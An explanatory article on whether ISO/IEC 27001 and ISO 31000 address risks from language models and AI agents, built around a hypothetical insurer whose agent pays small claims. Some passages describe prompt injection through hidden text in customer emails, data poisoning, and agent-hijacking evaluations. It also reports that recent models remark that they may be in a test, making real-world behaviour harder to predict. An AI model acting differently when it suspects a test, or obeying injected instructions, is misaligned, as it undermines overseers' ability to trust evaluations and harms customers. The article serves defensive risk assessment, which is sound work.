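# Do ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 31000 cover the risks of large language models and AI agents?

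## What do ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 31000 ask of an organisation?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An organisation that meets its requirements can obtain a certificate after an audit by an outside firm. ISO 31000 is a shorter ISO document with general advice on managing any kind of risk, such as a currency swing, a factory fire or a lawsuit. Organisations of any size and in any trade can use either document.

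Both standards predate the AI systems that companies now run. ISO 31000 dates from February 2018. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 came out on 25 October 2022, according to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about five weeks later. Neither text contains the words "language model". ISO/IEC 27001 was amended in 2024 to address climate change. Clause 4.1 of BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), the British edition of the amended text, now requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, but the standard has no equivalent requirement for AI. If the two standards cover AI at all, they do so through their general wording.

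### The management system in ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to build an information security management system (ISMS). An ISMS consists of policies, roles, risk assessments, controls and reviews; it is not a piece of software. A control is any measure that changes a risk, such as restricting access or keeping logs. The ISMS is meant to preserve three properties of information: confidentiality (only the right people can see it), integrity (it is accurate and complete) and availability (it is there when someone needs it).

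The requirements stand in clauses 4 to 10, and an organisation that claims conformity may not leave any of them out. In brief:

- Clause 4, context. The organisation works out which internal and external issues affect its information security, who has a stake in it, and what those parties require by law or contract. Then it draws the boundary of the ISMS. It has to consider where its own activities depend on those of other organisations, which matters a good deal if it rents its AI from somebody else.
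- Clause 5, leadership. Top management sets a security policy, hands out responsibilities and provides the resources.
- Clause 6, planning. This clause holds the rules on risk, along with security objectives and planned changes to the ISMS.
- Clause 7, support. Staff need the right competence and have to know the policy, and the organisation has to keep its documents in order.
- Clause 8, operation. The organisation carries out what it planned, repeats its risk assessments, and controls any outside products and services that bear on the ISMS.
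- Clause 9, performance evaluation. It measures how well the ISMS works, audits itself, and puts the results before management. The methods of measurement should give comparable and reproducible results. ANSI lists that sentence among the 2022 changes, because the 2013 edition had it only in a note.
- Clause 10, improvement. It corrects whatever failed to meet the requirements and keeps improving the system.

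Very little of this is about technology. ISO/IEC 27001 sets no minimum password length and no maximum level of risk. The organisation sets such limits itself, and then has to show that it has a working process for keeping to them. The 2022 text can therefore apply unchanged to a product from 2026, but for the same reason, applying it may not achieve much.

### Finding a risk and rating it

Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), sets the rules for risk assessment. To illustrate them with a traditional risk, suppose an insurer's staff carry customer files on laptops, which thieves sometimes steal.

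Before assessing any particular risk, the insurer has to decide how much risk it will accept and how it will carry out assessments. These are its criteria. It then identifies risks, which the clause ties to the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information within the scope of the ISMS. A stolen laptop means a loss of confidentiality, and also of availability if the files exist nowhere else. The insurer names a risk owner, who answers for that risk. It estimates the consequences of a theft and its "realistic likelihood", and uses both to determine a level of risk. Finally, it compares that level with its criteria and ranks the risk against the others that need treatment.

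The clause doesn't give a formula for the level of risk. A common method is to score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply them, so a fairly likely theft (4) with moderate consequences (3) scores 12. If the insurer has decided to accept nothing above 8, it has to act. The clause allows any method, as long as repeated assessments produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". This requirement is easy to meet for laptops, because the insurer knows how many it lost last year and laptops change little from one assessment to the next.

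Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires the organisation to reassess its risks at planned intervals and when significant changes "are proposed or occur", and to keep a record of the results. High Table, a consultancy, reprints the clause in its certification guide, *ISO 27001 Clause 8.2 Information Security Risk Assessment*. The organisation decides how long the intervals are and what makes a change significant.

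### Choosing controls and explaining the choice

Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, which is what the organisation does about a risk once it has rated it. People often reverse the order of the steps. The insurer first picks an option for the laptop risk, such as reducing it. It then determines all the controls that option requires, such as encrypting the disks and letting the IT department wipe a laptop remotely. Finally, it compares those controls with Annex A, the standard's list of 93 reference controls, to check that it has not missed any necessary ones.

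Annex A is therefore a check on the organisation's own choice of controls, not a list it must choose from. According to notes in the clause, organisations can design controls themselves or take them "from any source", and they can add to the controls in the annex, which "are not exhaustive". ANSI's comparison of the two editions shows that the 2013 edition described the annex as a "comprehensive list", while the 2022 edition describes it as a list of "possible" controls. This change makes it harder to argue that the standard ignores any risk missing from Annex A.

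The insurer records the outcome in a statement of applicability. This document has four ingredients:

1. the controls that the insurer considers necessary, wherever it found them;
2. its reasons for including each one;
3. whether it has put each one in place yet;
4. its reasons for excluding any control in Annex A that it does not use.

The organisation also draws up a risk treatment plan, and the risk owner must approve it and accept any remaining risk. A company can therefore conform to ISO/IEC 27001 while keeping a risk that would alarm its customers, as long as it assessed the risk by its own criteria and the risk owner accepted it.

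### The 93 controls

Each control in Annex A is a sentence or two long, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on implementing it. Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls*, an unofficial copy of the wording, shows the controls divided into four groups.

The 37 organisational controls deal with rules and relationships. They include an inventory of information and other assets (A.5.9), access rights (A.5.18), security in dealings with suppliers (A.5.19) and response to incidents (A.5.26). The 8 people controls include background checks, training, confidentiality agreements and a disciplinary process. Another 14 are physical, such as locked rooms, clear desks and protected cables. The remaining 34 are technological and include encryption, protection against malware (A.8.7), backups (A.8.13), logging (A.8.15), monitoring for anomalous behaviour (A.8.16), security testing of new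 software (A.8.29) and change management (A.8.32).

The 2013 edition had 114 controls. By ANSI's count, ISO and IEC reached the current 93 by merging 56 of them into 24 and adding 11 new ones. One of the new controls, threat intelligence (A.5.7), covers collecting and analysing information about threats. None of the 93 is specifically about AI, but many are worded broadly enough to apply to it. For example, a control that requires monitoring of "networks, systems and applications" covers an application that contains a language model.

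"Any source" also includes other ISO lists. Under the heading of "candidate necessary" controls, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the July 2026 overview of the family of standards, lists the general ISO/IEC 27002 and separate sets for telecommunications, cloud services and energy utilities, but none for AI. The word "candidate" fits clause 6.1.3, under which an organisation uses its own risk assessment to decide which controls it needs.

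### ISO 31000

ISO 31000 is 16 pages long and usually uses "should" where ISO/IEC 27001 uses "shall". It also defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (reprinted in the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Risk management*, 2018). An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be good, bad or both. The definition doesn't limit risk to information or to attacks. If the insurer's objectives include paying claims fairly, anything that makes fair payment uncertain is a risk, even if every file stays confidential, correct and available.

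Likelihood is the chance of something happening, which an organisation may express as a number or in words, on objective or subjective grounds. A control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. According to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect, which is useful to remember when considering AI safeguards.

The advice comes in three parts. The first is a set of eight principles for good risk management: it should be integrated into everything the organisation does, structured and comprehensive, customised to the organisation, inclusive of the people affected, dynamic, based on the best available information, attentive to human and cultural factors, and continually improving. Most of these are uncontroversial. The most relevant here is "dynamic", which means that risks can emerge, change or disappear as circumstances do, and that the organisation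 should anticipate and detect these changes in good time.

The framework covers the whole organisation. Leadership is at its centre, surrounded by integration, design, implementation, evaluation and improvement. In practice, senior managers publicly commit to managing risk, give named people authority over risks, fund the work, and periodically check whether the arrangements still suit the organisation.

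The process is the part a risk manager carries out from week to week, and ISO (2018) described it in more detail than the rest. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Scope, context and criteria. The organisation decides what it is assessing, looks at the surroundings, and specifies how much risk of what type it may take. The criteria should allow for combinations and sequences of several risks.
2. Identification. It looks for risks whether or not it controls their sources, and takes account of the limits of its own knowledge.
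3. Analysis. It considers likelihood, consequences, existing controls and how well they work, and how confident it is in all of this. ISO concede that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, and suggest combining several techniques when the consequences could be severe.
4. Evaluation. It compares the results with the criteria. It may decide to do nothing, to treat the risk, to study it further, to keep the controls it has, or to reconsider the objective itself.
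5. Treatment. It can avoid the activity, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood or the consequences, share the risk through insurance or contracts, retain it knowingly, or even take more of it to pursue an opportunity. Treatment can create new risks.

Consultation with the people concerned, monitoring and review, and record-keeping continue throughout the process. ISO describes the process as iterative, although the steps are listed in order, so an organisation can expect to return to an earlier step when it learns something new.

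Much of this resembles clause 6 of ISO/IEC 27001 by design. A note in clause 6.1.3 describes the security process as aligned with ISO 31000, and a note in clause 4.1 refers the reader to ISO 31000 on context. One can think of ISO/IEC 27001 as the ISO 31000 process applied to a narrower subject, with compulsory steps and an added list of controls.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the organisation's own page on the standard, says that ISO 31000 cannot be used for certification, though auditors may use it for guidance and companies may compare their practices with it. The 2009 edition also ruled out certification in its opening clause. The 2018 edition dropped that sentence, but ISO's position is the same, and it does not recognise a firm's claim to be "ISO 31000 certified". A new edition is being prepared. ISS's *Risk management* (2026), a catalogue page of the Serbian standards institute,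 shows a committee draft from January 2026.

### The insurer buys a language model

Suppose the insurer with the laptops has a certified ISMS and connects a language model, rented from an outside provider, to its claims inbox. The model reads each customer's email and file and drafts a reply, which an employee checks and sends. A year later, the insurer lets an AI agent handle claims of up to €500. The agent reads the email, decides whether the policy covers the loss and orders the payment without an employee's approval. Larger claims still go to a person.

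A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text that generates output from a prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives, which here is the insurer's standing instructions, the email and the file. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The model produces a reply about a burst pipe in this way, not from a rule that a programmer wrote.

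An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as email or payment systems, with limited human approval. The model may be the same one that drafted the insurer's letters, but its output now triggers actions. This distinction is central to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026), which separates a model's output from an agent's decision, and the decision from the action that follows. The book also separates access control, which governs the data a system may reach, from action control, which governs what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The insurer mostly needs access control while the model is only drafting letters, but it needs both once an agent can make payments.

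Four more terms describe how these systems differ from a laptop.

Non-determinism means that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. It occurs in LLMs because the software usually picks the next piece of text partly at random, in line with the probabilities. The insurer could enter the same email twice and get one correct reply and one wrong one. Turning the randomness down reduces the variation, but some can remain because of small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic.

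Data dependency means that a model's behaviour depends on its training data and on whatever it reads while in use. If the training data contained outdated insurance law, the model's drafts may repeat it. If an old version of the policy terms is still in the customer's file, the model may quote it. Data poisoning is tampering with such data to change how the model behaves. The insurer may be unable to inspect the training data because it belongs to the provider.

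Adaptive behaviour is a change in how a system behaves after the organisation has approved it. The organisation would recognise few of its causes as changes. The provider may retrain or update the model without changing the product's name. The agent may store notes from past cases and consult them later. Even if the model and its memory stay fixed, a new kind of email can trigger behaviour that nobody saw in testing.

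Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's email as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to read. A customer could falsely claim, in white type at the bottom of an email, that a supervisor has already approved the claim. At the drafting stage, this produces an odd letter that an employee will probably catch, but the agent may make a payment of €480. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "cross-layer cascades" for failures that spread from one layer of a system to another, and one of their examples is a poisoned document that leads to an action.

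### Four meanings of "cover"

People who disagree about whether ISO/IEC 27001 covers all this are often answering different questions. "Cover" could mean at least four separate things, each of which gives a different test.

1. Scope. Does the risk belong to the subject of the standard? For ISO/IEC 27001, it has to involve the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information inside the ISMS. For ISO 31000, it only has to affect an objective.
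2. Assessment. Can an organisation that follows the prescribed method find the risk and rate it sensibly?
3. Controls. Does a listed control reduce the risk?
4. Assurance. Does a certificate tell an outsider anything about how the organisation handles the risk?

ISO 31000 lists no controls and offers no certificate, so it fails the controls test and the assurance test for every risk, even a familiar one such as laptop theft. This is not a flaw in a guideline, but it makes the claim that "ISO 31000 applies to any risk" weaker than it sounds.

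The ISO/IEC 27001 scope test gives different results for different risks. For example, the insurer's LLM could make an error without any attacker being involved. It drafts a reply telling a customer that she has 60 days to send in a repair invoice, when her policy allows 30. The employee misses the error, the letter goes out, and a copy goes into the customer's file. The insurer's records now contain a false statement about her claim. Integrity means accuracy and completeness, so on a plain reading this risk passes the scope test.

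The controls test gives a different result. No control in the list is aimed at a system that has every permission it needs, works as its makers intended, and writes something untrue. The rules on access (A.5.15, A.8.3) make no difference, because the insurer had given the model permission to read the file and write the draft. Logging and backups would preserve the wrong number but not detect the error. A.5.33 protects records against falsification, but nobody falsified anything. The best candidates are A.8.26, on security requirements for applications, and A.8.29, on security testing. The insurer could decide that stating deadlines correctly is a security requirement and test for it. That would be sensible, but nothing in the wording of either control would prompt the insurer to do it.

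In the standard's defence, it lets the insurer fill the gap with a control of its own. For example, the insurer could have ordinary software copy deadlines from the policy database, so that the model never writes them, and list this control in the statement of applicability. Clause 6.1.3 requires the insurer to find such a control if it assesses the risk as above the level it accepts and chooses to reduce it.

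The defence does depend on the insurer noticing the risk. The insurer's statement of applicability must give a reason for leaving out any of the 93 controls, such as cabling security (A.7.12), but it needs no entry for a missing defence against prompt injection if nobody there has heard of prompt injection. An auditor might still ask why the risk assessment doesn't mention it, but only if the auditor has heard of it.

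## Which LLM and agent risks fall within their scope?

Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organization to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, whatever their cause. Language model risks such as prompt injection are therefore in scope if they could lead to one of these losses. ISO 31000 covers many more risks because it focuses on the organization's objectives.

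The table sorts ten risks from the insurer's claims work, on the assumption that the ISMS covers the claims department and the systems it runs, but not the model provider's data centre. In the ISO/IEC 27001 column, "disputed" means the standard's wording supports two answers. In the ISO 31000 column, it means the answer depends on which objectives the insurer has chosen.

| Risk | Example at the insurer | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO 31000 |
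|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | A reply contains another customer's medical details | Inside | Inside |
| Poisoned data | Someone tampers with the policy guide that the agent consults | Inside | Inside |
| Outage at the model provider | The agent stops for two days and claims pile up | Inside | Inside |
| Invented facts in a letter | The model writes 60 days where the policy allows 30 | Disputed | Inside |
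| Wrong payment | The agent pays €480 for damage that the policy excludes | Disputed | Inside |
| Over-reliance by staff | An employee approves drafts without reading them | Disputed | Inside |
| Stolen model | A thief copies the model from the provider | Outside for the insurer, inside for the provider | Inside |
| Biased decisions | The agent refuses more valid claims from people with foreign-sounding names | Outside | Disputed |
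| Harm to a claimant | A wrongful refusal leaves a family without heating | Outside | Disputed |
| Misuse by a customer | A customer gets the agent to write a fake invoice and uses it to cheat another company | Outside | Disputed |

Leaked data is the clearest case of a risk within scope. In the final draft of their 2026 overview of the security standards, ISO/IEC define confidentiality as keeping information from unauthorised "individuals, entities, or processes". An agent is a process in this sense. If it opens a file it has no permission to read, the insurer has a loss of confidentiality even if no person sees the contents.

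Poisoned data can be in the insurer's policy guide or in the provider's training data. The guide belongs to the insurer, so tampering with it is a loss of integrity inside the ISMS. The training data is outside the ISMS, but poisoning it can still cause a loss inside, for example if the model starts to reveal customer files. The insurer should then list the disclosure as its risk and the poisoned training data as a possible cause.

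The agent's outage probably falls within the scope of ISO/IEC 27001, because Annex A includes a control on the redundancy of information processing facilities (A.8.14). A strict reader could argue that the insurer has lost a service but no information, since staff can still open every claims file while the agent is down.

The theft of the model falls within the insurer's ISMS only if the insurer owns the model or holds it for someone else. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are information stored in a file, and the overview treats information as worth protecting in both cases. The insurer neither owns nor holds the weights of a model it rents, so their theft is outside its ISMS. If it ran its own copy or trained a model on old claims, the theft would be within its ISMS.

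Over-reliance is hard to classify because it is a cause of later harm. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of slides on the European Union's AI law, lists "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output too much, among the types of risk that the law covers. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an employee's inattention is in scope only if it leads to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, sending a customer an AI-written draft without reading it is in scope if the draft contains another customer's medical details, but not if it is merely rude.

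The wrong payment raises a similar problem, because money is not information. Suppose the agent misreads an exclusion and pays €480. The insurer has lost money, but the ledger records the payment correctly and the customer's email is intact. If a prompt injection caused the payment, the case for including it is stronger, since ISO/IEC's list of threats to information security includes "computer-assisted fraud". The insurer would still have to identify what information was compromised. The most likely candidate is the agent's false note in the file, "covered by the policy".

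The remaining risks harm people outside the company without compromising its information. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) separates these from harms inside an information system. One part of the map covers properties that the system itself should have, centred on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the other covers effects on individuals and society. Most effects in the second part start with a failure in the first, as when a prompt injection extracts personal data and so violates someone's privacy. But they can also occur when a malicious user misuses an AI system that is working properly. The fake invoice is an example, since nobody broke into anything and the insurer's files are still accurate.

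### Is a false statement in a file a loss of integrity?

For three of the ten risks, it is disputed whether they fall within the scope of ISO/IEC 27001. The false deadline is the best example to discuss. The letter gave the customer 60 days instead of 30, and a copy is in her file.

The case for including the model's mistake starts with the definition of integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". The file now contains an inaccurate statement, and the definition does not require that anyone tampered with it. ISO/IEC also name human errors as a threat to information security, alongside theft, sabotage and fire. If an employee had typed 60 instead of 30, that would therefore be an information security problem, and it is hard to see why the same mistake by a model would not be. The overview also mentions that an organisation can suffer if its information "lacks or loses integrity",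 and information that was wrong from the start would seem to lack it.

The case against including the letter is stronger than it first appears. ISO/IEC define information security as the "preservation" of the three properties, and nobody can preserve accuracy that was never there. The phrase "lacks or loses" may also support this case, because it implies that lacking integrity differs from losing it, and Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 refers only to a loss.

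A records manager could add that the saved letter is accurate as a record, because it is a true copy of what the insurer sent. Changing the 60 to 30 afterwards would falsify the record.

Treating every false statement as a loss of integrity would also make the security department responsible for the truth of everything the company writes, including optimistic sales forecasts. EU law treats accuracy and cybersecurity as separate requirements for high-risk AI systems, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. This is only weak evidence of what ISO/IEC meant, and European terminology is also unsettled. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses both a narrow sense of AI cybersecurity and a broader one that includes trustworthiness.

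The answer probably depends on what the insurer uses the file for. The letter is accurate evidence of what the insurer sent. But claims staff, and later the agent, also open the file to find out what the customer is entitled to. For that purpose, the file was accurate until the insurer saved the letter, which made it misleading. This is a loss of accuracy even in the strict sense of "loss", so including the saved letter seems the better reading.

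This answer has the awkward consequence that whether the error falls within scope depends on whether the insurer keeps a copy of the letter, and has little to do with how badly the error hurts the customer. If the insurer keeps no copy, she still misses her deadline, but none of the insurer's stored information has become less accurate, so the argument from the file no longer applies. One could still say that the letter itself is wrong information, but then the objection about preservation applies in full.

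The insurer has to decide for itself whether a false statement is a loss of integrity, and an auditor would struggle to fault either decision on the standard's wording alone. If the insurer decides it is not, clause 6.1.2 doesn't oblige it to identify the risk, so it doesn't need to name an owner, estimate a level or look for a control.

### Where the definition of integrity stands now

ISO/IEC 27001 does not define integrity. Clause 3 refers the reader to ISO/IEC 27000 without a date, which by ISO convention means the latest edition. Until July 2026, that was the 2018 edition, a vocabulary. In the foreword to the new edition, ISO/IEC describe it as "no longer a terminology document" and explain that its own clause 3 now defines only the terms used in that document.

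The new edition of ISO/IEC 27000 almost certainly still defines integrity. IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026), a consultancy's note on the edition, counts 65 deleted definitions and 12 that remain. The final draft, which national standards bodies voted on between April and June 2026, also has 12 definitions, including integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". By IsecT's count, all but five of the published definitions come from other standards in the family, and the final draft has exactly five definitions with no credited source, including integrity.

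ISO/IEC could have added a note on whether information can fail to meet the definition without anyone altering it, but the final draft has none. The insurer can therefore still rely on the old wording.

### Risk to objectives and risk to people

The false letter clearly falls within the scope of ISO 31000 because it could lead to a complaint, a payment or a lost customer, all of which affect the insurer's objectives. The cases at the bottom of the table are harder to decide because the people harmed are outside the company.

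The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its definition of risk on harm to people. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) connects this definition to the law's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights such as human dignity and the protection of personal data.

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) pointed out that the EU's draft law did not define "risk", and set out two possible definitions: ISO 31000's "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the probability and severity of harm, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a 2014 guide to covering safety in standards. The legislators later adopted Guide 51's wording almost unchanged.

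The conflict is therefore partly between two traditions within ISO. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Guide 51 as the root of many standards on the risks that products pose to their users and others. The European Commission places the AI Act in the same tradition as EU laws on machinery, toys and medical devices. A toy manufacturer, for example, has to assess whether a child could choke on a part, separately from any effect on its own finances. ISO 31000 comes from the other tradition, which concerns how organisations are run. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) also distinguishes a legal tradition based on rights from a managerial one based on processes, and puts ISO 31000 in the managerial one.

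ISO/IEC's security overview repeats ISO 31000's definition of risk and shortly afterwards describes risk as a combination of likelihood and consequence, which sounds much like the AI Act. ISO/IEC and the Act differ in what counts as a consequence. For ISO/IEC, it is an outcome "affecting objectives", and the organisation treats a risk until the remainder is acceptable "to the organization". Under the AI Act, severity means how severe the harm is for whoever suffers it. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, a draft European standard written for the Act, ties acceptable risk to "the current values of society", although it too leaves the company to set the actual level.

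*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) also notes that ISO's definition of risk, unlike the AI Act's, includes good effects as well as bad ones. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 200 valid claims a year, worth €300 each (€60,000 in total), and most of them come from customers with foreign-sounding names. Ten of the customers complain, and the insurer pays their claims (€3,000) and spends €100 on handling each complaint (€1,000). The insurer is then €56,000 better off than if it had paid every claim. If it considers only profit, this is a favourable deviation from what it expected, so it could record the faulty agent in its risk register as an opportunity. Under the AI Act's definition, the discrimination is a harm regardless of what the insurer earns from it.

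This is roughly why EU bodies find the organisation-centred definition unsuitable. The Commission's slides compared two ISO/IEC standards on AI with the AI Act and found them misaligned on several points, including their definition of risk and their focus on the organisation at the expense of the product. JRC described "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals. These findings are not independent, because the slides' two presenters also co-wrote the JRC brief. But the European standards committee for AI acted on a similar view. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the committee declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO/IEC, citing "the specificities of the European context".

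The AI Act's definition of risk directs attention to the right people, but harm to them can be harder to rate than a loss of revenue. Multiplying probability by severity works well enough for burns and broken bones, but it is much less clear how severe an injury to someone's dignity is, or how to compare it with a loss of privacy. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* starts from this tension between a numerical formula and legal values.

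### What if the insurer doesn't care?

Defenders of ISO 31000 can reply that it places no limit on an organisation's objectives. The insurer could adopt the objective that no customer should lose a valid claim because of its software. Each of the 200 refusals would then be a bad effect on an objective, and the €56,000 would be no excuse. ISO 31000 encourages such an objective, since one of its principles is to include the people affected. An insurer that wants to obey anti-discrimination law also already has an objective that the biased refusals threaten.

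The reply is correct but incomplete. ISO's definition allows an organisation to count harm to outsiders, and a conscientious insurer could use ISO 31000 to manage all ten risks in the table.

If the insurer adopts no such objective, however, neither standard requires it to correct the biased refusals. ISO 31000 is only advice, so the insurer could follow its whole process, discover the refusals, compare them with its criteria and leave the agent as it is. Auditors do check conformity with ISO/IEC 27001, but that standard covers information security, and a biased refusal that the agent recorded accurately and kept confidential is outside its scope.

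The insurer could also adopt the fairness objective and later drop it if it proves too expensive. This would still be consistent with ISO 31000, which lists reconsidering the objective as an option at the evaluation step. Even if the insurer keeps the objective, it decides how many wrongful refusals to tolerate. Customers bear the remaining risk that its managers accept, and ISO advises consulting them but does not give them a veto.

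Legal compliance is a firmer basis than goodwill, but it covers only harms that are illegal. Refusing claims because of a customer's ethnic origin is illegal in the EU. An agent that is worse at understanding clumsy writing may not break any law, although the customers it misunderstands still don't get their money.

The AI Act may not settle the matter for this insurer either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats a customer-service agent as high-risk if a company integrates it into insurance decisions. The Act's own list is narrower and refers to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so an agent that handles claims for burst pipes may well be outside it. Dhiman reports that an amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed the main duties for systems on the list until 2 December 2027.

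ISO's management standard for AI requires a separate assessment of impacts on individuals and society for systems with high potential impact. ISO/IEC 42005 explains this assessment in more detail. But an insurer that uses only ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 31000 has no such requirement. Whether it assesses the harm to the family without heating depends mostly on the objectives its managers chose.

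## Can their risk assessment handle outputs that vary and systems that change?

The methods in both standards can handle outputs that vary if the organisation runs enough tests and treats the results as rates. They work less well for systems that change. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a new assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes, but an AI agent can change in ways that nobody proposes or notices.

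Once the insurer accepts that a wrong payment is in scope, it has to estimate how likely one is. For stolen laptops, it could count last year's thefts. A new agent has no such history, so the insurer has to rely mostly on tests.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the insurer's agent handles 10,000 emails a day. Before launch, staff try it on 300 test emails and it gets every one right. That result alone doesn't show that errors are rare.

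If the agent failed on 1% of emails, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The clean test rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, the highest failure rate p still plausible after n clean runs solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and is approximately 3/n. At a 1% failure rate, the agent would fail 100 times a day, and if each failure were a wrong payment of €480, the insurer would lose €48,000 a day.

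| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But an insurer that can tolerate only one wrong payment a day would need about 30,000 tests without an error to show, by testing alone, that it meets that standard.

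The rating also depends on the unit used for likelihood, such as per email or per day. An assessor who considers 1% per email rare might score the likelihood as 1 out of 5 and the consequence of losing €480 as 2. The product is 2, well below the insurer's limit of 8. Another assessor might ask how likely a wrong payment is on any given day. At 1% per email it is practically certain, so the likelihood scores 5, the product is 10, and the insurer has to act. Both assessors have followed clause 6.1.2, and neither standard specifies the unit. The insurer can prevent the disagreement by writing the unit into its criteria beforehand.

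An agent's small error rates also add up over a long task. If a claim takes 20 independent steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, all 20 succeed in 0.99^20 of cases, or about 82%. The other 18%, or 1,800 claims a day, would have at least one faulty step. Some of these would still end well because an agent can notice and correct a mistake. The insurer learns more from testing whole claims than from testing each step separately.

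### What the calculations assume

LLM runs don't quite meet two assumptions behind all of these figures: that runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't help predict the next, and that every run has the same chance of failing. An agent that misreads the exclusion for flood damage will probably misread it in most emails about floods, and 300 test emails about burst pipes would not reveal this. Running a single email 300 times is no better, since it only measures how much the agent's output varies on that email.

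Whether repeated attempts count as independent can make a large difference to a risk estimate. In July 2026, Anthropic published tests of its model Claude Opus 5 in which attackers made 10 attempts at each of 129 simulated browser tasks. With the company's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.23%, at 95% confidence. But attempts at the same task have a lot in common, and if each task counts as only one trial, the limit rises to about 2.3%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, and it applies only to tasks and attacks like those in the test.

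The insurer also needs to know whether the agent handles the same kind of case correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Each of the five could solve at least one variant in every group within four tries, so they mostly lacked consistency rather than ability. Across all 18 models, including smaller and faster ones, the gap between what a model could do at its best and what it did reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

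These percentages don't transfer directly to claims emails. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that reads only text may do better, though one that judges photographs of water damage may not. The questions also involved no tools or long tasks. An assessor can still use the method, which is to repeat each test, vary it slightly, and report how often the agent got everything right as well as its average score.

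The wording of the instructions also affects the results. *Measured or Real* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on 2,365 school science questions, each asked in 32 configurations that differed in wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. The researchers measured how reliably the results showed which questions were difficult for a model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single configuration scored at most 0.65 for every model, while the average over all 32 scored at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

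This affects whether assessments can meet ISO/IEC 27001's requirement for "consistent, valid and comparable" results. Two assessors at the insurer could test the same agent with slightly different instructions and disagree about which types of claim it handles poorly. Averaging over many wordings would help, but testing 300 emails with 32 wordings would take 9,600 runs.

Test results are also valid only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models commented more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test. The company acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Running more tests doesn't correct for this, but the insurer could make its tests resemble real claims as closely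 as possible.

### Attackers who try again

A fraudster whose first email fails can send another. If each email has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An assessor who rates the attack's likelihood at 1% has counted only a single email and so understates the risk, because sending a hundred costs the fraudster almost nothing.

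The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, ran early tests of this problem. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes agents that carried out simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks while reading data that contained an attacker's hidden instructions. The underlying model had a good record against known attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model using some of the office tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of these new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments.

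The agent was the same in both cases. An assessor who tested it only with published attacks would have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of seven, even with a method that gave consistent and comparable results.

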